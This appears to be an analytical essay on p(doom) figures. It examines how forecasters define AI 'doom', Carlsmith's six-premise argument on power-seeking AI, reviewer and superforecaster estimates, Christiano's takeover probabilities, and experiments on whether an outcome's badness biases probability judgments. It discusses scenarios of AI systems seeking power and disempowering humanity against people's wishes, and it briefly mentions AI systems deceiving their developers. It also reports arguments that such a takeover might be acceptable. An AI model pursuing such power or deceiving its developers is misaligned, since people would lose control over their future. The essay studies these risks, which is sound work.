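The Sizzltek wiki copy lists Yoshua Bengio at 50%, but his own overall figure was about 20%. In the 2023 interview the wiki cites, Bengio gave a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a probability of more than 50% that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 25%, which is close to his overall figure. An editor seems to have mistaken one of the two probabilities for their product.

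Globaia's *How It Could Go* handles such differences better than most lists. Its chart uses a different marker shape for each of at least four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate us, whether we will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. Globaia also removed any figure it could not trace to the person's own words, so Sutton's 0% would need a better source to appear.

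Even with the markers, any figure for things going "very badly" includes a value judgment. A separate Globaia chart avoids this by placing 34 imagined futures on two axes, one for how much control humans keep and one for how well they fare. A future in which people live well under AI rule would be low on the first axis and high on the second.

Deadlines matter as well. Globaia converts a probability P of disaster by 2100 into a constant yearly risk p with the formula

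1 − P = (1 − p)⁷⁵

The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI works out to about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% to about 1 in 2,500. An undated figure can't be converted to a yearly rate, and neither can Sutton's statement that succession is inevitable "over time".

### A small poll on what counts as doom

In an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers picked the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The scale ran from a suffering catastrophe and human extinction at one end to a richer but more unequal world at the other. In the middle, AI kills around 10% of humanity and takes control. Two of the milder scenarios were bloodless takeovers in which AI stops people from settling space but human welfare rises rapidly.

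About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Twelve people also estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if developed, would cause mass loss of life, with a median of 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%, though only five to seven people answered. The organiser put the group's p(doom) at 15% because the typical respondent left disempowerment out. Someone who gave 15% to each outcome and counted both as doom would have said 30%.

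One respondent put the chance of disempowerment at 60% and the chance of catastrophe much lower, and pointed out that for people with such views, it matters a great deal whether disempowerment counts. Another respondent counted even a bloodless takeover, because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future.

The poll is weak evidence about how many people hold each view, because its respondents chose to take part and most came from a single forum. Even in a random sample, 17 people out of 21 would be compatible with a true share from about 60% to 92%. The organiser also expected some readers to disagree with the order of the scenarios. This matters because choosing one point on the scale implies a view about every scenario on either side of it.

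The 80%'s answers don't show that they wouldn't mind AI rule. Both bloodless takeover scenarios include rapidly rising welfare, so respondents were judging an unusually pleasant kind of disempowerment. They could also think a takeover would be very bad but reserve the word "doom" for something worse. Most of them may well consider extinction doom, which would make their view very different from Sutton's as the Wikipedia note describes it.

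### Whether to drop the term, split it or keep it

Critics of p(doom) often start with its vagueness. One reports meeting people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humans but put their p(doom) at roughly zero because the AI would keep a few thousand alive for science or for trade with aliens. Other people leave gradual disempowerment out of their estimates because they are thinking only about the next five or ten years. Vagueness is often harmless, as when somebody says they are worried about AI, but a percentage looks precise, so listeners are less likely to ask what it refers to.

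Another complaint is that a single p(doom) figure hides how much the risk depends on what people do. Someone who thinks building superintelligence would be terribly dangerous may still have a low p(doom) because they expect humanity to be sensible enough to stop. A government could easily take that low number to mean that it needn't do anything, which is the opposite of what the person believes. Forecasters could avoid this by giving one probability for the case where development continues and another for the case where governments intervene.

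Averaging the figures can also count the same opinions more than once, because each person's figure may already reflect other people's views. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has given more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% after taking others' views into account.

Many critics would split p(doom) into separate probabilities. One safety researcher wrote that p(doom) could mean the probability of AI takeover, human extinction, extinction through takeover, or the loss of all value in the future, and that these probabilities are "pretty different". The same researcher considers "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a perfectly reasonable question. Another critic prefers measures such as extinction or a given fall in population, because people with unusual values don't agree on what a catastrophe is. Someone who believes that only suffering matters, for example, would consider a painless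 end to all life the best possible outcome.

Defenders of p(doom) mostly concede that it is vague, though anyone unsure what "doom" means can ask. One defender, who asks podcast guests for their figure, says it provides only about one bit of information, but an important one. More than a third of the guests give a figure below 10% or above 90%, or reject the question. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, this defender thought their disagreement about policy became much clearer once Tegmark had said more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%. Other defenders point out that many worried researchers rarely volunteer how worried they are, and that asking for a number gets them to say.

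A participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found it frustrating to argue about a well-defined version of p(doom), but doing so did show that the main disagreement was about whether AI would be transformative this century. That is a good argument for using a defined number, but a weaker one for using the term without a definition.

The one-bit defence works best when a low answer means that somebody expects little to happen, so it works badly for people like Sutton. A low answer groups him with LeCun, yet he expects the succession that LeCun's critics fear. If AI systems began to gain power quickly, LeCun should become more worried, while Sutton might feel that things were going to plan. A podcast host could reveal the difference with a follow-up question, but survey researchers can't ask one after the fact.

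### How two people can halve a median

How people who don't mind takeover affect a survey's results depends on how likely they think it is. Suppose eleven people give the probabilities of AI takeover in the top row below. All eleven think a bad outcome could only come from takeover, and nine are sure takeover would be bad. The other two don't mind it at all, so they answer zero when asked for the probability of a bad outcome.

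| Question, and who doesn't mind | Answers (%) | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 | 10% | 17.6% | 6 |
| Bad outcome, if the people at 50% and 60% don't mind | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 | 5% | 7.6% | 4 |
| Bad outcome, if the two people at 1% don't mind | 0, 0, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 | 10% | 17.5% | 6 |

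In both of the lower rows, two of the eleven people don't mind takeover, and all eleven give takeover the same probability as before. The median halves and the mean falls by more than half if those two are the people most convinced that takeover is coming, but both barely change if the two hardly expect it.

The fall in the mean has a simple formula:

Fall in mean = share who don't mind × their average probability of takeover

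This gives 10 percentage points (2/11 × 55%) for the people at 50% and 60%, and about 0.2 points (2/11 × 1%) for the people at 1%. The median is less predictable because it depends on which answers lie near the middle. Here it would fall to 5% even if only the person at 60% didn't mind.

Separate averages for probability and badness would not be enough to recover the right answer. Let p be each person's probability of takeover and b their probability that a takeover would be bad, which is 1 for nine of the eleven people and 0 for the other two. Then

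mean(p × b) = mean(p) × mean(b) + cov(p, b)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if people who consider takeover more likely also tend to think it worse, and negative if they tend to think it less bad. The true mean is 7.6% if the people at 50% and 60% are the ones who don't mind being replaced, and 17.5% if the people at 1% are. Multiplying the averages gives 17.6% × 9/11, or 14.4%, in both cases, so the covariance is about −6.8 points in the first and +3.0 points in the second. Researchers need both answers from each person to calculate it.

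The same arithmetic applies to the gap in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the mean was 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment and 9% for "extremely bad". If researchers who don't mind disempowerment caused the entire gap of about 7 points, and they gave disempowerment a 60% chance on average, they would have to make up 12% of respondents (0.12 × 60% = 7.2%). If they gave it a 30% chance on average, they would have to make up 24%.

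### How many people accept replacement?

Nobody can say from the available evidence whether 12% is realistic. AI Impacts, Bensinger and the organisers of the 2026 summit did not ask researchers how good or bad it would be for AI to replace humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that some participants did not see displacement as negative, but did not report how many. The other evidence about people in the AI industry is mostly anecdotes and informal impressions, and there is even less evidence about the public.

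According to Jacobin, Google co-founder Larry Page considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction from AI as "speciesist". Anecdotes about a few prominent people are weak evidence of how common the view is, because journalists have good reason to seek out people with the most startling opinions.

Others seem resigned to losing control but don't welcome it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. The employee called this "not my preferred outcome", but much better than everybody dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that many people there regard handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

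Someone like this employee could lower a survey's risk figures without being a successionist. They should give a very high probability when asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but they might count only the futures in which everyone dies when asked about an "extremely bad" outcome. If such resignation is common at AI companies, the 12% in the calculation above would be easier to reach than the number of outright successionists suggests, but three weeks of conversations in one city aren't enough to show that it is common.

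Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label hides how widely people in Silicon Valley accept the end of biological humanity. According to Torres, many who reject successionism still want "posthumans" to replace our species, provided these are transformed people, such as uploaded minds. Torres presents this as the dominant outlook in Silicon Valley, but offers an interpretation of a movement's ideas rather than a count of its members.

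Torres's distinction matters for any future count of people who would not mind being replaced. Someone who hopes to upload their mind might agree that posthumans should replace *Homo sapiens*, yet be horrified by an independent AI system taking control. A survey that asked only whether replacing humanity would be acceptable would group this person with Sutton, although the two would react very differently to an AI takeover.

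## Carlsmith's argument: a separate probability for whether disempowerment is a catastrophe

Sutton's p(doom) of 0% would be much easier to interpret alongside his probability that AI takes over. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, provides both kinds of number in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that misaligned AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the estimate into six premises, and each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

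| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build "APS" systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
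| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes plans and understands what it could do with power over people.

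The first five premises are about what will happen, and together they give disempowerment a 5.4% chance. The sixth is that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and including it gives a 5.1% chance of catastrophe. The argument uses the opening formula, P(takeover) × P(bad | takeover), with the first factor split into five.

The fifth premise can be true even if no single system rules the world and nobody dies. Carlsmith compares people with chimpanzees, which have little say in their own future even though no single human rules them and humans compete with each other all the time. AI systems could also gain much of their power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services.

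Carlsmith gives this premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of disempowering everyone. People might contain the first systems that go wrong, then recall products, pass new laws or ban some kinds of AI. But if people had already let the damage get that far, the world would be in serious trouble.

The argument covers only disempowerment that people don't intend. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, as long as people choose it knowingly. A successionist who expects a voluntary handover would therefore assign low probabilities to the earlier premises, and their answer to the sixth would not reflect their approval of the handover.

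In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not give new probabilities for the six premises, but a change to the sixth, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, can't explain the increase. Raising it to 100% would only increase the total from 5.1% to 5.4%. He must have raised his probability for at least one of the first five premises, or for catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

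### Why Carlsmith answered 95%

Carlsmith loosely follows Ord and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. He invites readers to substitute their own definition, which makes their answers harder to compare. He thinks AI systems that take power against people's wishes probably won't use it for anything people would value.

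Carlsmith is sceptical of some people's hope that all highly intelligent minds will end up with similar goals, perhaps because those goals are objectively right. If programmers build an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to realise that it ought to win. Intelligent humans have also committed plenty of atrocities. AI systems might still cooperate with others out of self-interest, but he thinks it unwise to rely on this when they are much more powerful than us.

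Carlsmith also finds it plausible that only a small range of goals would lead to a good future if a powerful system pursued them to the extreme. An AI system that wanted to maximise clicks on a website would have no reason to preserve most of what people care about, even though it would not be evil. He admits that he hadn't thought very much about the sixth premise.

### Reasons for a lower answer

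Open Philanthropy invited reviewers to give their own probabilities for the premises. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, makes the fullest case for a low probability on the sixth premise, putting it at 50%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's first reason is that the AI systems that succeed in taking over would mostly have faults too mild to provoke much resistance. He expects people to fight hard against a system with terrible goals, as they fought the Nazis, and probably to win. A system with milder faults might, for example, maximise gross domestic product (GDP), making people rich but neglecting opera. Aschenbrenner compares this outcome to a political party you dislike coming to power. He also thinks human society already does something like maximising GDP, so it would be no great loss if an AI system did the same.

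His second reason is that AI systems might have better values than people. Evolution is crude, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and training might do the same for AI. A more intelligent system might also be better at working out what is right.

Carlsmith sees little reason to think the systems that took control would be benign, because in most cases where the first five premises are true, he expects that people wanted to keep control and couldn't. He suspects that if an AI system pursued GDP relentlessly, GDP would stop tracking human welfare. He also doubts that a system trained to maximise clicks would acquire anything like human morality just because its training resembled evolution. But he grants that people who are pessimistic enough about humanity's own future would think there is less to lose.

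The argument about mild systems works only if people can usually stop an AI system they object to. Whether they can depends on the balance of power between people and AI, so the sixth premise is not purely a value judgment. When they estimated the premise's probability, Aschenbrenner mostly pictured people who hardly minded losing control, while Carlsmith pictured people who had tried to keep control and failed.

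Other reasons for a low answer depend more on ethics. Carlsmith mentions that the AI systems might be conscious, feel pleasure or get what they want, which could make their future valuable. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who answered 80%, thought it plausible that people should have given the systems power but refused. In that case, the systems would be taking something they had a fair claim to.

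People may also disagree about what "disempowerment" covers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Bales's argument that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Suppose two forecasters assume the first four premises are true. Both see a 10% chance that AI systems take all power and treat people terribly, and a 30% chance that people lose their influence but live comfortably. Neither considers the second outcome a catastrophe.

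| Meaning of "disempowerment" | Fifth premise | Sixth premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Only the terrible one | 10% | 100% | 10% |

These two people agree about everything except the meaning of "disempowerment", but anyone who saw only their answers to the sixth premise would think they had very different values. Comparing people's answers to that premise is therefore risky unless they define the word the same way.

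### What the reviewers and superforecasters answered

Carlsmith collected the reviewers' answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Ten of them gave a probability for the sixth premise. Three answered 98%, and six others answered 95%, 90%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 50%. The tenth gave a probability far below 0.1%, but may have misread the question.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. They answered alone, then questioned each other's answers on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May. Their median forecasts for the six premises, in order, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40% (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*).

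The next table compares these with Carlsmith's own answers and those of five reviewers: Aschenbrenner, Tarsney, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the philosopher David Thorstad.

| | First five premises multiplied | Sixth premise | All six multiplied | Stated overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44.4% | 98% | 43.6% | 65% |
| Carlsmith | 5.4% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
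| Tarsney | 4.4% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 1.0% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.54% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.52% | 40% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Aschenbrenner's total shows how much the sixth premise can matter. His first five answers multiply to

25% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 20% = 1.04%

and the sixth halves this to 0.52%. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 95%, his total would have been about 1%, still only a fifth of Carlsmith's. The rest of the gap comes from two forecasts. Aschenbrenner gave APS systems by 2070 a 25% chance (Carlsmith gave 65%), and he thought disempowerment half as likely given the first four premises.

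Thorstad's total is by far the lowest in the table, but he is among the reviewers most convinced that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He thinks it almost certainly would be, and his total is low because he puts the chance of disempowerment at about one in four million. Someone who saw only the totals might have guessed that he didn't think AI rule would be bad.

The superforecasters' low total also comes mainly from their forecasts for the fourth and fifth premises, which they thought much less likely than Carlsmith did. They thought the first three more likely. If they had given the sixth premise Carlsmith's 95% instead of 40%, their medians would multiply to 0.5%, a tenth of his total. If he had used their 40%, his total would be 2.2%.

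One of the superforecasters, an AI expert, gave both the fifth and the sixth premise 0.1%. Their first five answers multiply to about 1 in 10,000, and including the sixth lowers the product to about 1 in 10 million. They might have thought that life under AI systems would be fine, or they might have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, which disempowerment doesn't require.

Carlsmith is less willing to defer to the superforecasters on the sixth premise because he considers it largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. This seems reasonable, because a good record of predicting events is not much evidence of good judgment about which futures are valuable.

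Asking for a probability here is also odd. Aschenbrenner could sensibly answer 50% because he was unsure what values AI systems would have, but a convinced successionist's answer of 0% would be a value judgment, not a forecast. The superforecasters' median of 40% could come from a group of undecided people or from two firmly opposed camps with a few people in between.

A probability also doesn't measure how bad disempowerment would be. Someone who thinks it would be a serious loss, but not quite an existential catastrophe, has to give the same low probability as someone who would welcome disempowerment.

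### Whether multiplying many steps makes the total too low

Several reviewers objected to the method itself, particularly to what critics call the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways a long chain of premises could make the risk look too small.

When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. For example, an estimate for the fifth premise should assume a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. People who picture today's world instead will probably be too optimistic.

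People may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities, and the resulting error grows with each added step. If someone thinks each of six steps is 98% likely but never writes more than 90%, their answers multiply to 53% instead of 89%.

The third problem is that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% probability to the six premises together, but 35–40% to an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route.

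Some reviewers' answers suggest that the effect is real. Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he was worried about this fallacy. Garfinkel's multiply to only 0.41%, which surprised him, and he would have guessed closer to 2% at the time. Removing the sixth premise only raises his total to 0.54%, so the method of estimation mattered more for him than the value judgment.

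The superforecasters' stated overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their medians. It was also higher than the 0.5% they implied for disempowerment, although the catastrophe can't happen without disempowerment. No individual could consistently hold all these views, but each median may come from a different person, so the gap is weaker evidence of bias than Garfinkel's surprise.

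A direct guess isn't necessarily better. Carlsmith replies in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many separate things must happen for it to be true. If a catastrophe needs six things to happen, the direct guess may be too high. But Nate Soares of MIRI argued that survival is what requires many things to go right, and anyone who multiplied the probabilities of those steps could underestimate the chance of survival.

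To test for the effect, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises:

65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%

This is close to his original total, but the test is weak because he was used to thinking in six steps and tried to keep his answers consistent. The short version also loses the separate value judgment. Its last premise is that AI systems "disempower humans at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", so the 20% again covers both what happens and whether it is catastrophic. Soares's version has the same drawback. A better version would combine the first five premises into one question about disempowerment and keep the sixth separate.

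Separate steps make an old estimate easier to update. Someone who now considers APS systems certain to arrive by 2070 can set the first premise to 100%, which raises Carlsmith's total to 7.9% and Aschenbrenner's to 2.1%. They might also want to change the later premises, since an earlier arrival would leave less time to work out how to make such systems safe.

### Christiano's three probabilities

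Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, separates the outcomes without using a chain of premises. Fortune (2023) reported on a podcast interview in which he discussed a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario". He had seen people misinterpret numbers he gave on a podcast, so in 2023 he published a list that included these three estimates:

- AI takeover: 22%
- Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI: 20%
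- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years: 46%

Christiano uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half. The 22% consists of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that their AI-built successors do later. The three estimates overlap, so adding them would count some futures two or three times. His more detailed figures divide the possibilities roughly as follows.

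| | Most humans die | Most humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 11% | 11% |
| No takeover, but humanity's future is irreversibly damaged | 9% | 15% |
| Neither | – | 54% |

The top row adds up to the 22% for takeover, and the left column to the 20% for most humans dying. All four figures in the first two rows make up the 46%. The 15% includes a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, and humanity driving itself crazy during a period of very fast change. (The split of the top row is approximate, because Christiano's figure for deaths covers only ten years, though he expects almost any takeover to happen within that time.)

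A journalist could report Christiano's risk as 20%, 22% or 46% without misquoting him. Calling the 46% his probability of extinction would be badly wrong, because most people survive in more than half of the futures it includes.

Value judgments affect two of the three figures. Christiano counts every takeover as irreversible damage, though he says a takeover "may not even be an objectively terrible future" and expects it only to be pretty bad on average. Someone who made the same forecasts but didn't mind takeovers that most people survive would answer 35% instead of 46%.

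His definition of takeover is also narrower than one based only on control. It requires that people failed to build AI systems that share our values or care a lot about helping us. Permanent rule by benevolent AI systems would not count towards his 22%. Of the three figures, only the one for most humans dying doesn't depend on a judgment about people's or AI systems' values.

Christiano asks readers not to take the numbers too literally, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. A difference between 20% and 22% therefore means very little, but the distinction between the outcomes is still useful.

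In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

The 15% matches his 2023 figure for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, but the two figures cover different periods. The older one covered everything up to roughly the point when AI makes human mental work obsolete, however long that takes. The new one covers only three years, so he probably became more worried about the near future. The word "catastrophic" also makes the figures harder to compare, because it could exclude a loss of control that turns out well.

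Christiano adds that if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die", but he gives no probability for this. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) nevertheless presents his remarks as support for a warning about extinction, next to Geoffrey Hinton's comment that a 10% risk of extinction seems reasonable. If Christiano still thought, as he did in 2023, that most people would die in about half of takeovers, his 15% would imply a 7% or 8% chance that most people die, and a lower chance of extinction.

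## Experiments on whether an outcome's badness changes the probability people give it

Carlsmith gives one probability that AI systems will disempower humanity and another that this would be a catastrophe. Separating the two only works if people can forecast an event without their feelings about it affecting the forecast. If dread or hope makes AI takeover seem more likely, answers to even a plainly worded question about whether it will happen will partly reflect respondents' values.

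No experiment appears to have tested whether the badness of AI takeover changes the probability people give it. Psychologists have tested for this effect with poisonous apples, falling bombs, illnesses and small sums of money. When people estimate a probability directly, the effects have mostly been small or absent.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

An estimate can be too high or too low, and one mistake may be much worse than the other. If a doctor mentions a "slight chance" of skin cancer, a patient who underestimates it may skip check-ups and die, while a patient who overestimates it only has unnecessary check-ups. Weber (1994) argues in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* that people shift their estimates away from the worse mistake, often without noticing.

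A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Two people look at the same evidence and think it supports every probability of AI takeover from 0% to 20% equally well. The first thinks underestimating by a point does three times as much harm as overestimating by a point, because governments would fail to prepare. The second thinks the reverse, because exaggerated fears would hold up useful technology. To minimise the expected harm, each should answer

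answer = 20% × k / (k + 1)

where k is the cost of underestimating by a point divided by the cost of overestimating by a point. The first person has k = 3 and answers 15%, and the second has k = 1/3 and answers 5%. (At 15%, an underestimate is a third as likely as an overestimate but three times as costly, so the first person gains nothing by moving up or down.) Both would answer 10% if they only wanted to be as accurate as possible.

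Some of the evidence in Weber's review concerns prices. Birnbaum and Stegner gave people several valuations of a used car and asked them to judge its true value. Those who imagined acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low valuations, and those who imagined acting for the seller gave more weight to the high ones.

The evidence on probabilities comes largely from Weber and Hilton. In 1990, they asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using phrases like "slight chance". Most people gave a higher probability for stomach trouble than for skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either one gave a higher probability for skin cancer.

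This is fairly weak evidence about surveys of AI risk. Weber and Hilton's participants were interpreting somebody else's vague phrase, while survey respondents supply the number themselves. Severity also reliably raised the numbers only in four scenarios from an earlier study, and the severe one, a flu shot with life-threatening side effects, was also the one that left the patient with a decision to make. Weber acknowledges research by Bar-Hillel and Budescu in which people who estimated probabilities directly showed little systematic distortion.

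Weber expects hope to raise estimates too. Someone who underestimates the chance of a good outcome may not work for it, and so miss an opportunity to make it happen. If this is right, both a person who dreads AI takeover and a successionist eager to bring it about would overestimate its probability, while someone who didn't care either way would be unaffected. But a successionist who feared that alarming forecasts would lead to a ban on advanced AI would have a reason to underestimate it.

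### Poisonous apples and sour apples

To test the effect of severity, an experimenter needs an event whose true probability everyone can see. In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) used a picture of an orchard as a grid of 2,236 cells in two colours, with yellow cells for trees with bad apples. Some participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there, while others read that the bad apples were only sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random.

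Each participant did this for three pictures, in which yellow cells made up under 5%, half, and over 90% of the orchard. Each picture had too many cells to count in a reasonable time. Because both groups saw the same pictures, any consistent difference between them had to come from the story.

The poison group gave higher estimates, and the result held up in two repeats. Harris then tried a story about a bomber plane, in two experiments that the paper leaves out, and the effect disappeared. (The differences in points below are approximate and follow from the reported test statistics.)

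| Story | People analysed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | 5 points higher for poison |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | Poisonous or sour apples | 3 points higher for poison |
| Orchard, new colours and proportions | 227 | Poisonous or sour apples | 3 points higher for poison |
| Falling bomb | 61 | Crowded city or empty fields | No detectable difference |
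| Falling bomb, with a grid over the picture | 110 | Crowded city or empty fields | No detectable difference |
| Orchard, poisonous apples only | 192 | Farmer can still act or has run out of options | 3 points higher if he can act |
| Debris from training flights | 205 | Town or wasteland, with or without a decision to make | Higher for the town, but only with a decision to make |

The prospect of a child's death may have raised estimates, when the destruction of a city didn't, because the farmer can still act on his estimate. In the bomber story the plane has to drop its bomb, so nobody can use the estimate to prevent anything, and an underestimate does no harm. The farmer might still keep his daughter out of the orchard.

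The sixth experiment in the table tested this explanation. Some participants read that the farmer had tried everything and could not keep his "free-spirited daughter" away. Others read that he was considering an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting her, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The apples were equally deadly in both versions, but participants gave higher estimates when he could still act. The only exception was the picture with over 90% bad apples, for which the estimates did not differ.

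The last experiment is less convincing. Its planned comparisons came out as expected, but the overall test of whether having a decision to make changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant.

Harris and colleagues conclude that an outcome's badness doesn't by itself bias probability estimates. People raise their estimates when an underestimate could lead someone to make a terrible decision. Fear alone would not explain this well, because people usually fear events more when they can't control them.

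Many people who dread AI takeover think governments could still prevent it, and they may know that journalists and politicians quote survey results. On Harris and colleagues' account, these people would tend to give too high a probability, while people who think takeover is unavoidable or don't mind it would not. A survey could then find that people who fear takeover give it a higher probability than successionists do, even if both groups had drawn the same conclusions from the evidence.

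An extra 3 to 5 points would raise an answer of 2% to between 5% and 7%. That is a large change in a survey with a median of 5%, but it would explain little of the gap between a person who says 2% and one who says 60%. There is also no good reason to expect an effect of the same size for AI takeover, whose probability nobody can estimate by looking at a coloured grid.

Asking people to be honest might not remove such a bias, because they may not know they have it. In a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese, people playing the buyer or seller of a used truck privately estimated the other side's limit. They had no reason to exaggerate, since their opponents never saw the estimates, but they were still too optimistic. When both sides revealed their limits at the end, some participants preferred to believe that their opponents were lying.

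### Wishful thinking

If people overestimate the chance of what they want, a person who dreads AI takeover would underestimate its probability, and a successionist who looks forward to it would overestimate it. The orchard experiments suggest instead that people who dread takeover would overestimate its probability.

Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the research on wishful thinking and found little evidence that an outcome's desirability directly biases probability estimates. Their analysis covered experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was and gave participants no control over it, according to Windschitl and colleagues (2010).

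Wishful thinking shows up more clearly when people have to guess what will happen than when they judge how likely it is. In one common experiment, participants say whether they will draw a marked card from a deck, and they say yes more often if a marked card wins them something. Windschitl and colleagues' results suggest that people know their guesses are optimistic when they make them. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) also reports that people's desires affect outright predictions and judgments of likelihood differently.

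A survey that asked "Will AI take over by 2100, yes or no?" would therefore be more vulnerable to wishful thinking than one that asked for a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about the year in which AI will displace humans may fall in between, since participants had to name one date.

Some experiments seem to show people inflating the probability of what they want, but most have another explanation. In 1965, Pruitt and Hoge showed participants a sequence of flashes from two lights and asked for the probability that a particular light would flash next. Participants stood to gain or lose up to 50 cents if it did, and the more they stood to gain, the higher the probability they gave. They may have doubted that a psychologist would take their money. Price divided people into two darts teams, and each team rated its own members' chances more highly. That could reflect team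 loyalty, which makes people think well of their own side even when they aren't predicting anything.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu's "The elusive wishful thinking effect" reports the most extensive direct test, with about 1,300 probability judgments. Good outcomes got higher probabilities than neutral ones in only 30% of them. Harris later ran four experiments with more emotional and personally relevant stories about good outcomes and also found no effect.

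Another theory holds that any strong stake, good or bad, makes an outcome seem more likely. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that people become aroused when they have something at stake and mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is probable. If so, people who strongly feared or welcomed AI takeover would overestimate its probability. But de Molière and Harris (2016) failed to reproduce the earlier results, and their combined analysis favoured there being no effect.

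Optimism is easier to find outside the laboratory. Israeli football fans overrated their own teams even when betting money. Bar-Hillel and Budescu suggest that cases like this can come from "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence". A fan who has read all week about the home team's strengths may draw a reasonable conclusion from one-sided facts. Massey and colleagues (2011) add that experience can improve people's predictions without reducing their optimism, because it also gives them more ways to justify the prediction they prefer.

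That could easily happen with AI. Someone who dreads takeover may read a lot about AI systems that deceive their developers, while someone who looks forward to AI successors may read about systems that cooperate. Their forecasts would then differ because of what they value, even if neither reasoned badly about what they had read. The laboratory experiments that show everyone the same picture can't detect this influence, because all the participants have the same evidence.

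### Liking a technology and judging its risks

People tend to believe that risky technologies have few benefits and that beneficial ones have few risks, though many technologies have a lot of both. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, propose that people judge a technology's risks and benefits by consulting their general feeling about it. If they like it, they rate its benefits high and its risks low.

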